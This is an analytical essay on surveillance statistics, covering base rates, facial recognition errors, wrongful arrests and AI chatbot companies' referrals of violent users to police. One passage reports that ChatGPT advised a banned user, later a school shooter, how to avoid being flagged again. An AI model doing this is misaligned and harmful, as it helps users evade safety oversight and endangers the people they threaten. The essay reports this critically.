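The rarity of a surveillance system's targets mostly determines how much checking its flags require. When almost everyone is innocent, wrongly flagging even a tiny share of them can produce far more false flags than correct ones.

### From base rate to precision

The base rate, b, is the share of people who really are what the system looks for. The detection rate, d, is the share of those people whom the system flags, and the false positive rate, f, is the share of everybody else whom it flags. Among N people, the system makes N × b × d correct flags and N × (1 − b) × f wrong ones. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

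precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives the same rule in the form of odds:

odds that a flagged person is a real target = b/(1 − b) × d/f

Here b/(1 − b) is the odds, before any flag, that a person is a real target. The likelihood ratio, d/f, is how many times more likely the system is to flag a real target than an innocent person.

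Suppose that one person in a million is plotting mass murder in a country of 330 million people, about the size of the United States. A system flags 99 per cent of plotters and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else, which would be very good for a test of people's intentions. It would flag 327 of the 330 plotters, along with about 330,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for each plotter. The probability that a flagged person is a plotter is therefore about 0.1 per cent. People who hear that the system is right about 99.9 per cent of innocent people may instead assume that a flagged person is almost certainly guilty, a mistake psychologists call the base rate fallacy.

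For a flagged person to be as likely a plotter as not, the likelihood ratio has to be about a million, so the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in a million. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent hardly helps, because it catches three more plotters but still flags the same 330,000 innocent people.

A higher base rate helps a great deal, as the same test shows when applied to different groups.

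| Plotters in the group | Precision | Innocent people flagged per plotter flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,010 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 0.1 |

Targeted surveillance falls near the bottom of the table. If one in a hundred of the people named in credible tips is a plotter, a test that is too inaccurate for screening a whole country becomes useful.

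The worked example also assumes that the system judges each person once. If it judged everyone daily, and its errors on different days were unrelated, a 0.1 per cent daily false positive rate would flag 31 per cent of innocent people, or about 100 million, at least once a year. In reality the total would be lower because the system would flag the same people repeatedly, but a false positive rate is still hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers.

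### A second check needs new evidence

An obvious remedy is to test the flagged people again. Suppose a second test has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently. It wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the 330,000 innocent people, or 330, and correctly flags 323 of the 327 plotters. Plotters then make up 49.5 per cent of those still flagged. A third such test would leave 320 plotters and, on average, less than one innocent person.

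But two checks rarely make independent errors if both read the same data. The chemistry teacher whose purchases resemble a bomb-maker's will look like a bomb-maker to any reviewer who sees only the purchases. If the second check clears half of the innocent people instead of 99.9 per cent, 165,000 remain, or about 510 for each plotter still flagged. Even if it clears nine in ten, about 100 remain for each plotter. Asking the same model twice, or asking two models trained on much the same text, is likely to have this weakness. A call to the teacher's school would bring in new evidence, but making such calls about everyone flagged would intrude further on 330,000 innocent people.

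*An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by the digital rights group epicenter.works, reports official figures on Austria's analysis of airline passenger records between February and mid-May 2019. The system processed 7.6 million records and produced about 490 hits a day. That would be about 50,000 hits over the whole period, of which 51 proved to be real matches, or about one in a thousand. Airport staff intervened in 30 cases. Most of the other flagged passengers probably never knew that an official had looked at their records, so the burden on each was small, but staff still had to verify every hit.

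### The objection of 2007 and 2008

Schneier (2007), in *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, used similar arithmetic against American programmes that searched large databases for signs of terrorism. Schneier, a security technologist, imagined a billion events a year that might be plots, only one of which was real. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent event in a hundred would raise 10 million false alarms a year, about 27,000 a day. (The essay's figure of 270,000 is a slip.)

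Schneier contrasted the search for terrorists with credit card fraud, where automated searches work well. Thieves misuse about 1 per cent of American cards each year, their spending follows familiar patterns, and one phone call can resolve a false alarm. At that base rate, about half the alarms from his imaginary terrorism detector would be correct.

The arithmetic alone does not show that such a system would be useless, as he concludes. In the example of 330 million people, a flagged person is about a thousand times likelier to be a plotter than someone picked at random. Doctors use screening tests with low precision when the follow-up is quick and harmless. If two police officers spent an hour on each of the 330,000 flags, the work would take fewer than 400 full-time officers a year, which a large country could easily afford. But an hour's conversation may clear the plotter too. A follow-up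 thorough enough to catch a careful liar, such as a house search, would do serious harm if police repeated it a thousand times for each plotter.

The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), written by a committee of American scientists and security experts, called automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". The committee mainly criticised software that looks for anything unusual, because most unusual behaviour is innocent and the false leads would exhaust investigators. It was more favourable to software that looks for patterns seen in earlier attacks. Even if such software caught only imitators, it would force other terrorists to use unproven methods. But the committee wanted any match to prompt further investigation and never to justify an arrest or a search by itself. It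 also found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the programmes then in use.

### What stronger AI changes

Some of the committee's reasons have weakened since 2008. The National Research Council noted that most data on terrorists consisted of free text, video and audio, which the software of the time handled poorly. Language models can process all the text and much of the rest. In principle, many weak signals can then be combined into a strong one, because independent signals multiply the odds. If someone showed twenty independent signals, each twice as common among plotters as among other people, the odds that they were a plotter would rise about a millionfold (2²⁰).

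The signals would have to be independent, though, and a novelist researching a thriller may show a dozen of them for that one reason. A good model can use context that older software misses, such as the fact that the person writes novels. This could remove many of the false positives that a list of suspicious words would produce.

Second reviews have also become very cheap. At $4 per million tokens, it would cost about $66,000 to have Gemini 4 Argon read 50,000 tokens about each of the 330,000 flagged people. Having an investigator spend ten hours on each person, at $50 an hour, would cost $165 million. If the state has records that the first check did not use, the model can also draw on those, which makes its errors less dependent on the first check's errors.

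A model that has learned from general text may need few examples to recognise preparations for an attack, but measuring how often it succeeds still requires real cases, and stronger models do not increase the number of past plotters available for testing. If a system correctly flagged all of 30 known plotters, statisticians could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses fewer than about one in ten. A government could measure false positives on far more people, but it would have to investigate everyone the system flagged, and finding no plot does not prove there was none.

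Offenders also adapt. The committee expected terrorists to use encryption, code words and several identities, and a plotter today could test messages on a commercial AI model to see which ones it flags as suspicious. Innocent people have no reason to take such precautions. If these precautions cut the detection rate from 99 to 10 per cent, the system would catch 33 plotters and still flag 330,000 innocent people, or 10,000 for each plotter caught. AI companies that refer users' conversations to the police face the same adaptation and shortage of known cases.

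### Recognising a face and predicting intent

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with photographs on a watchlist. A match is either right or wrong, and an officer can often find out which within minutes from an identity card or fingerprints. A prediction that somebody will commit murder next month can't be checked this way, because the outcome isn't settled yet. The National Research Council found good scientific support for reading simple emotions from behaviour and bodily signs, weak support for detecting deception, and none for detecting terrorist intent. It also warned that judging intent usually means judging people by their friends and what they read, whereas capability leaves more objective traces, such as purchases and training.

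London has the most useful record of how facial recognition performs on the street. Its main force, the Metropolitan Police (the Met), usually runs the technology from a van with cameras on the roof. The Met's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 counted 3,147,436 faces and 2,077 alerts. In *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the Met reported ten false alerts and 962 arrests. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested none of them.

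The Met gives its false alert rate as 0.0003 per cent, which is ten false alerts divided by all the faces scanned. Nearly all of those faces belonged to people who were not on the watchlist, so this is close to the false positive rate, f. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong. That share is ten out of 2,077, or 0.48 per cent (one in 208), so the precision is 99.5 per cent. Both error rates are correct, but the second is about 1,500 times the first.

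The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) also defines the false alert rate per passer-by and advises forces to keep it at 0.1 per cent or less in most situations. Over the Met's year, that limit would have allowed about 3,100 false alerts, more than the number of correct alerts. A force could therefore meet the guideline while most of its alerts were wrong.

Precision has improved greatly. According to South West Londoner, 87.5 per cent of the Met's alerts were false in 2020. The Met's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists all 295 deployments from 6 January to 16 October 2026, with 1,496 arrests. About a dozen alerts have no classification, but even if all were wrong, only about 1 per cent of all alerts would be false. The table compares the Met's totals with those from a trial by the British Transport Police, the force responsible for railways.

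| | Met, Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 | Met, Jan to Oct 2026 | British Transport Police trial, Feb to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 3,147,436 | about 4.65 million | over 330,000 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 2,878 | 1 |
| False alerts | 10 | 17 | 1 |
| False alerts per face | 1 in 315,000 | 1 in 274,000 | 1 in 330,000 |
| False share of alerts | 0.48% | 0.59% | 100% |

The British Transport Police's trial of facial recognition at London stations scanned 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was wrong. These figures come from *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group opposed to the technology. The force uses the same software as the Met, NEC's NeoFace, and made false alerts at almost the same rate per face. The Met gets one correct alert for every 1,500 or so faces, a rate that would have produced more than 200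 correct alerts in the trial. The most likely explanation for the difference is that very few people on the trial's watchlist walked past, although the software might have missed some who did. Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026) reported that the force has since extended the trial to Underground stations.

The number of correct alerts in the Met's record varies widely from place to place. On 17 July 2026, cameras in Brixton Road counted 28,555 faces and made 25 alerts. On 6 August, cameras in Leicester Square counted 28,189 faces and made one. If only one person in a million were a target, the Met's false alert rate of one in 315,000 would still produce about three wrong alerts for every right one. The Met's precision in finding people already wanted by the courts therefore does not indicate how precisely a state could find rare plotters, which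 would also involve the harder task of judging intent.

The Met counts an alert as true if the person is on the watchlist, which is not always grounds for an arrest. The watchlist includes people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders whom officers want to check. Fewer than half of the alerts in the 2024–25 figures led to an arrest.

### The people whom the cameras miss

The Met's figures don't measure how many people on the watchlist walk past unrecognised, because the software makes no alert when it misses someone, and nobody knows that the person was there. The College of Policing says the only way to measure the detection rate is to put known people, such as police staff, on a special watchlist, send them past the cameras and count the alerts.

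The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used footage of such a test. In 2022, 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each. The laboratory used software from Corsight, a rival of NEC, to compare the footage with about 180,000 custody photographs. It then scaled down the number of false matches to fit a watchlist of 18,000, about the size of the Met's. Corsight's software scores similarity, so a higher threshold is stricter.

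| Threshold | Share of listed people found | False matches expected among people not listed |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 92% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 |

At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the software missed about one in nine people on the watchlist. If the Met's software performed the same, it would have missed about 255 people while making the 2,067 correct alerts in its 2024–25 figures. The real number could be higher or lower, because the Met's software is different and wanted people may hide their faces, whereas the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones.

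### Unequal errors

The Met's cameras wrongly matched ten people in 2024–25, eight of whom were Black. The force said this was "based on a very small sample size" and that no imbalance was statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025).

Even ten false alerts provide some evidence. Research by London Assembly member Zoë Garbett found that more than half of the Met's deployments in 2024 were in areas with above-average Black populations. Of the three areas she named, Thornton Heath had the highest share of Black residents, at 40 per cent. If 40 per cent of all passers-by had been Black and false alerts had been equally likely for everyone, the chance of at least eight Black people among the ten would have been about 1.2 per cent. By the usual 5 per cent standard, the imbalance is statistically insignificant only if about half or more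 of the people scanned were Black. The Met may have used a different test or comparison group, and an area's residents are only a rough guide to who walks down its high street.

Some groups can be wrongly flagged more often than others even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. A Black passer-by is more likely to resemble somebody on a watchlist that contains many Black faces. People who live where the police often deploy camera vans are also scanned more often, which gives the software more chances to misidentify them.

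In its test of Corsight's software, the National Physical Laboratory used a watchlist with about equal numbers of custody photographs of Asian, Black and white men and women, so the list's make-up could not explain differences in false matches between groups. At the very lenient threshold of 40, with the full list of 180,000 photographs, the software wrongly matched Black women on 10.2 per cent of their walks past the cameras and white women on 0.24 per cent. At 50 the difference between groups was still statistically significant. At 55 only three volunteers had false matches, too few to show whether a difference remained, and above 61 nobody had any. The software's detection rate at 55 was highest for Black men, at 94 per cent, and lowest for white men, at 86 per cent, though that gap could have been due to chance.

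A strict threshold therefore reduces the harm from unequal errors by making all false matches rare, but the system then misses more wanted people. The laboratory has also tested the NEC software that the Met uses. The Met interprets the result as showing no statistically significant bias, but others have disputed this, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Older software was often much worse. Computer Weekly cites a 2019 comparison of 189 algorithms in which they were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and Asian faces than white ones.

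### Wrongful arrests after a face match

American police more often use facial recognition after a crime, to search a large collection of photographs for the face in a video. The risk of a wrong match is greater than with a London van. Suppose a stranger's photograph has a one-in-a-million chance of resembling the suspect closely enough to count as a match. A search of 20 million photographs will then return about 20 strangers. The real offender adds at most one more candidate, and if the collection does not include him, every candidate is innocent.

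A detective who then compares the two photographs adds little protection, because the software has already used the same images to pick out the faces that look most alike. Work records, phone locations or bank transactions can provide independent evidence.

In Kentucky, a detective investigating a suspicious cheque ran a still from a bank's camera through a face search and identified Alain Vizcay Osorio as the suspect. According to *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article in the Argentine legal journal Diario Judicial, Osorio resembled the suspect only in being a Black man with facial hair. The detective wrote in his criminal complaint that he had found the photograph with "investigative tools". Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and held him for 15 days. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the suspect presented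 the cheque.

Robert Dillon told Florida police that he was more than 300 miles away when a man tried to lure a child from a restaurant. The police used a facial recognition match to challenge his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). In his lawsuit, described in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, Dillon says that the software worked from grainy footage and listed him as only one of several possible matches. He also accuses the investigating officer of treating the result as a near-certain identification and leaving evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application.

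Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts about 1,200 miles away in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports her claim that a Fargo detective sought the warrant without any evidence to support a match from Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police. By the time she was released, she had lost her home, car and belongings.

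Showing identification does not always clear someone who has been wrongly matched. In 2023 a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man it had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a photo driving licence. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the police officer suspected him of conspiring with someone at the licensing department, and a supervisor told the officer to arrest him. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened. South West Londoner reports that in London in 2024, officers responding to a false alert held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes and demanded his fingerprints, even though he showed them several documents. They did not arrest him.

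The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* found that at least 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after face matches without other evidence. According to Fortune's (2025) account of the investigation, officers in most cases had not gathered basic information such as alibis. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, an American research group, counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests, as reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* (2026). Nobody can calculate an error rate from that count, because it omits cases that never came to light and the total number of arrests after face matches is unknown.

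Human review can work. Attack of the Fanboy recounts that, according to Lipps's lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it. But a written rule did not protect Osorio, whose lawsuit says the detective's department allowed face matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed, ruling that the US constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI system's uncorroborated conclusion. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge also refused, at this stage, to shield the detective from personal liability.

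## Chatbot monitoring as a working test

Companies that run chatbots screen everybody's conversations to find the few users who mean to kill someone, which is harder than matching faces. ChatGPT alone has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and OpenAI has no prior reason to suspect almost any of them. This screening is mass surveillance by a private company, and it tests whether software can pick a malicious minority out of an enormous population.

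### From a message to a police visit

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out how the company monitors conversations. Automated tools scan what people write and upload. They include classifiers, which sort text into categories such as threatening or harmless, and AI models that can reason about longer passages. When a tool flags an account, a trained employee reads the conversation and looks for patterns in the user's earlier behaviour. The employee can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria. If the investigators find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

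Each step leaves a smaller group with a higher share of real plotters, but the employee and the investigators mostly read the same words as the software and can make the same mistakes. The police are usually the first who can find new evidence, such as whether the user owns a gun.

The threshold also has two parts, and a threat must meet both. A threat that seems serious may not appear imminent if the user mentions no date. OpenAI handles threats of suicide differently. In September 2025, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company directed suicidal users to crisis hotlines and, citing privacy, did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

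### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described gun violence over several days. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, says some employees thought her messages signalled real violence to come and wanted to alert the police. The company's leaders decided against it, and OpenAI closed the account. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, later explained in a letter to the Canadian government that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

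Van Rootselaar soon began using a second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), based partly on her chat history, reports that ChatGPT advised her how to avoid being flagged again. Over the following months she discussed firearms, explosives, suicide and imagined mass shootings with it, and uploaded a photograph of a large-capacity magazine she had 3D-printed. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who came back, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public.

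On 10 February 2026 she shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then drove to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five children aged 12 and 13 and a staff member, severely wounded two other people, and killed herself.

O'Leary wrote 16 days later that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to refer an account, and under the new criteria it would have referred the one it banned in June. According to the letter, at least some of this work took place several months earlier. If the new criteria were in force before the shooting, OpenAI could have caught the case by applying them to accounts it had already closed.

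The software and the reviewers had both picked out a future killer from hundreds of millions of users, eight months before the attack. The false negative came at the last step, when the company decided not to tell anyone. The early detection supports the view that AI can find rare attackers, but only if few other accounts looked equally alarming.

Mint describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which OpenAI staff went through about ten cases to decide on criteria for referral. The company had reported a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting, but not a teenager in Texas who spent hours role-playing an attack on his own school and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself holding a gun. As far as employees know, the Texas teenager has not hurt anyone. His messages sound at least as dangerous as what OpenAI has described from Van Rootselaar's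 first account, so a rule loose enough to catch her would probably have led police to visit him too, and many parents at his school would have wanted that.

Nobody knows whether a referral in June would have prevented the shooting. Police could have spoken to the family and learned that Van Rootselaar had a history of psychiatric hospitalisation, independent evidence of a kind that OpenAI lacked. But she did much of her preparation after June, and may have done some of it elsewhere. American prosecutors accuse James Cody Bryant, of Washington state, of giving her advice and money in daily conversations on Discord, a messaging platform, during the last six months. Bryant has pleaded not guilty.

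Closing the account without a referral may have been the worst available choice, because the user learned that somebody had noticed her while everyone around her remained unaware.

### When companies did tell the police

In March 2026 Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old investment bank employee in Florida, told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. According to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, he described waiting for her with flowers in the car park of her gym and shooting her if she rejected him. He also said he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and police arrested him. He pleaded guilty in August to charges including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and a judge sentenced him to eight years' probation.

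Zhou had named a victim, a place and his weapons, so his case would have met even the older criteria. He had also called and texted the woman repeatedly and sent her photographs of the guns, which gave police evidence from outside the chat. She could have reported him herself, so the referral may have prevented a murder or may only have led to an earlier arrest.

Anthropic also screens conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and has people review the most serious flags. Its known referrals have had mixed results. On 14 August 2026, a user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic banned him and notified the San Francisco police four days later. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and police did not arrest him.

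In September a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office and wrote the next night that she had a new gun. After Anthropic reported her to the police, they arrested her and prosecutors charged her with a felony. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), the sheriff said she had described Claude as a kind of diary.

On 2 December, police near Seoul searched the flat of a man who had threatened eight days earlier to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic had alerted the FBI, which asked the South Korean police for help, and they traced him through his IP address. The police kept a tactical unit on standby. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI* says they found no explosives and did not book him, and that he said he had been joking.

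The delays of four and eight days are hard to reconcile with a threshold of imminent danger, at least if the companies and the police took the threats at face value. Two of these three referrals also concerned threats to Anthropic itself, which it has an obvious reason to take seriously. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic treats threats to strangers the same way. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies cover what it may disclose but not who decides, how fast, or against what threshold.

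Arrests and convictions are a poor guide to how many attacks referrals prevent. Florida makes it a felony to send a written threat of a mass shooting in any form that another person may view, whether or not the writer intends to carry it out. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* suggests that a chatbot conversation may fall under this law. The company's reviewers are the people most likely to view such a conversation. If the courts accept that reading, monitoring will be part of what makes the conversation a crime, and the arrest of someone who never meant to hurt anyone could count as a successful referral.

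### Two hundred referrals, and the numbers that are missing

OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement, according to reporting summarised by Mint. In a post on 30 October 2026, the company said it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter. At that pace, it would make more than 800 a year, at least 27 times the old rate. The company said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

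The 200 referrals amount to one for every six million of the company's roughly 1.2 billion weekly users. This ratio shows how selective the company is, but it would be the same if all 200 people had been harmless. If 190 of them were real attackers and the company missed only ten others, precision and the detection rate would both be 95 per cent. If only ten were real attackers and the company missed 2,000 others, precision would be 5 per cent and the detection rate 0.5 per cent.

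To tell these possibilities apart, outsiders would need to know how many of the referrals proved groundless and how many attackers the company never referred. They would also need to know how many conversations the software flags, how many of those a person reads, and how long those conversations wait for review. OpenAI has published none of these figures. Rijo notes that it also has not said which countries received the referrals or how many led to charges.

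The number of flags determines how many people's private conversations are read by an employee, and staff time limits that number. If the software flagged one user in 100,000 each week, and a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each, OpenAI would need about 75 full-time reviewers. At one user in 1,000, it would need 7,500. A company with too few reviewers has to set its software to flag fewer users, read more quickly or let flagged conversations wait, and each of these makes it more likely to miss an attacker.

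OpenAI linked to only two news reports as evidence for its claim about disrupted plots. One concerns a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach. This is probably Zhou's case, since Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* says he lived there. The other concerns a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI's information reached Brazil through the FBI. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see whether he was answering a question or playing along with a story.

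Neither case seems to belong to that quarter. Zhou wrote his threats in March, and 54 days before 13 August was 20 June.

Even OpenAI may not know how many referrals were groundless, because when police visit someone who then does nothing, either the visit prevented harm or there was never any danger. Investigators can look for weapons, written plans or a chosen target, which would at least separate serious preparation from idle talk. OpenAI could publish how often they found any of these. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing particular figures.

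Some missed attackers can be counted, because attacks become public. In November 2026 the inquiry into the 2024 murders of three girls in Southport, England, reviewed a list of more than 30 cases worldwide in which attackers had allegedly used AI. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that the cases involved 11 AI models and more than 70 deaths. Brian Fishman, who heads policy on strategic risks at OpenAI, told the inquiry that the number of cases did not surprise him because ChatGPT is so widely used. But some attackers may have asked for nothing suspicious. A 16-year-old in Finland, for example, allegedly got a map of a school campus, which thousands of new pupils might also want. To calculate a detection rate, somebody would have to read each attacker's conversations and judge whether a careful reviewer could have recognised the danger.

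### Whether the law should require a report

On 21 September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the central allegation is that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police. Families of the victims had already filed seven lawsuits. Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company.

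The closest precedent in California is the Tarasoff case of 1976, in which the state's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That rule would fit the case of Zhou's former girlfriend well, but not that of the children in Tumbler Ridge if, as OpenAI maintains, the first account contained no credible plan. A reviewer at OpenAI also knows less about a user than a therapist knows about a patient, because the reviewer sees only what the user has typed.

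The way OpenAI made its decision gives supporters of a legal duty to report a strong argument. Employees whose job was to recognise danger thought they had found it, but executives with a commercial interest in users' trust overruled them. A law would reduce that discretion and apply the same threshold to every company. Failing to report a threat may lead to eight deaths, which is far worse than the unpleasant afternoon a groundless report may cause.

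The harm a groundless report does depends on how the police respond. If one referral in a thousand prevented a killing, saving that life might justify a thousand short conversations with the police. It would be harder to justify a thousand detentions as long as the Brazilian farmer's, which would add up to 148 years in custody.

The main objection is that intent is hard to read from text. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* asks how an AI model, or a person, is supposed to guess whether a user is planning a murder or writing a murder mystery. Historians of terrorism and frightened teenagers also describe violence in detail. At the 2025 meeting, OpenAI's lawyers argued for giving users more privacy, and Mint reports that the company has also warned of the distress to a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced. Futurism adds that heavily armed officers can make a mental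 health crisis worse, and that a malicious user could type threats while posing as someone else to get that person's home raided.

People who expect to be reported may also stop confiding in chatbots. As many as one in eight American adolescents have turned to chatbots for mental health support, often because chatbots seem private and nonjudgmental. Some of them have violent thoughts that they will never act on, and a few might be talked out of acting. Techdirt's *OpenAI’s answer to ChatGPT-related suicide lawsuit* (2025) warns that holding AI companies liable leads them to spy on users and report them. The article was responding to changes that OpenAI announced after it was sued by the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself. If troubled users go silent or switch to a model on their own computer, where no company can see what they type, monitoring will miss the people it is most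 important to reach. Researchers have measured this chilling effect of surveillance in other settings, but nobody has published a comparable measurement for chatbot referrals.

A legal duty could also produce too many reports. A company penalised for missing attackers but not for reporting harmless people would report almost everyone it had doubts about. Something similar may already happen in finance, where American institutions file millions of suspicious activity reports each year and few lead to any follow-up by law enforcement. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* describes a similar warning from a YouTube executive to the Southport inquiry. YouTube has an interest in avoiding the work, but it would have a lot to report. Reporting also has limits. People had referred the Southport killer three times to Prevent, the British programme against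 radicalisation, and the inquiry found that the authorities could and should have stopped him.

A law would avoid most of these problems if it required companies to report only threats against an identifiable victim by someone who seems to have the means to carry them out. It would produce few reports, and police could check them quickly. It would have required OpenAI to report Zhou, which OpenAI did anyway, but probably not Van Rootselaar. To reach cases like hers, a law would have to cover people who write about violence at length without naming a target or a date, a group that also includes most of the novelists and distressed teenagers.

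### A company watches and the state receives the result

When officials ask for a user's data, OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process unless it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In a referral, by contrast, the company searches first, and the police learn of the user only once it has found something. No judge has to approve the search, because the US Constitution limits searches by the government but generally not by private firms.

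OpenAI now refers more cases to the authorities than it receives in comparable government requests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. In the next three months, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases on its own initiative. Anthropic's figures for late 2025 list no emergency requests, but Tom's Hardware notes that they exclude Anthropic's voluntary referrals.

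American law already requires companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Software can recognise a known illegal image by comparing it with a stored digital fingerprint, and possessing the image is itself a crime, so the company has to guess much less about intent.

The child abuse law also does not require companies to search. If it did, courts might treat them as agents of the government, and the constitutional limits would then apply to what they found. A duty to report threats of violence would probably have to leave searching voluntary too. The duty would then fall most heavily on the companies that search the most, and a company could avoid it by stopping its searches.

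## How being watched changes the behaviour of the guilty and the innocent

Surveillance can deter someone from committing a crime if they expect the police to find out. The same expectation can deter someone else from doing something lawful that an official might misread. In both cases people act on their own estimate of what the watcher will notice and do, which may be badly wrong. For example, a dummy camera can deter a thief, but a real one can't if nobody knows it is there.

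### Weighing the chance of capture

Economists treat crime as a gamble. An offender expects to gain g from a crime, believes that the chance of capture is p, and regards the penalty as equivalent to losing F. The crime is worth committing if

g > p × F

Suppose a thief can get $300 for a stolen phone and regards a conviction as equivalent to losing $2,000. If the chance of capture is 10 per cent, the expected loss is $200, so the theft is worthwhile. At 20 per cent, the expected loss is $400 and it no longer is. Doubling the penalty would have the same effect in this model, but criminologists have generally found that offenders respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. The economist Gary Becker, who formalised the model in 1968, showed that people who like risk would respond this way, because they prefer a small chance of a heavy penalty to a larger chance of a lighter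 one with the same expected loss. Many offenders also care little about the distant future, so a sixth year in prison deters them less than the first.

A similar rule describes the innocent. Somebody will avoid a lawful act worth v if v is less than q × L, where q is the believed chance that a watcher will misinterpret the act and L is the harm that would follow. Reading about dirty bombs out of idle curiosity may be worth ten cents to someone. If he thinks a police investigation would be as bad as losing $10,000, he will read something else when he believes the chance of one is above 1 in 100,000. The real risk may be far smaller, but he has no way to find out. Surveillance therefore most easily deters lawful acts that are worth little to the person doing them, even though some of these, such as following the news or signing a petition, matter a great deal when millions of people do them.

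### Street cameras and a DNA database

*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 40 years of research on closed-circuit television. Cameras reduced crime by an average of 13 per cent across 76 studies, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018), which described a version of the review written for Sweden's crime prevention council. The reduction was largest and most consistent in car parks. It was also larger where staff actively monitored the cameras and, as Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Surveillance for Crime Prevention* notes, where the cameras were combined with other measures.

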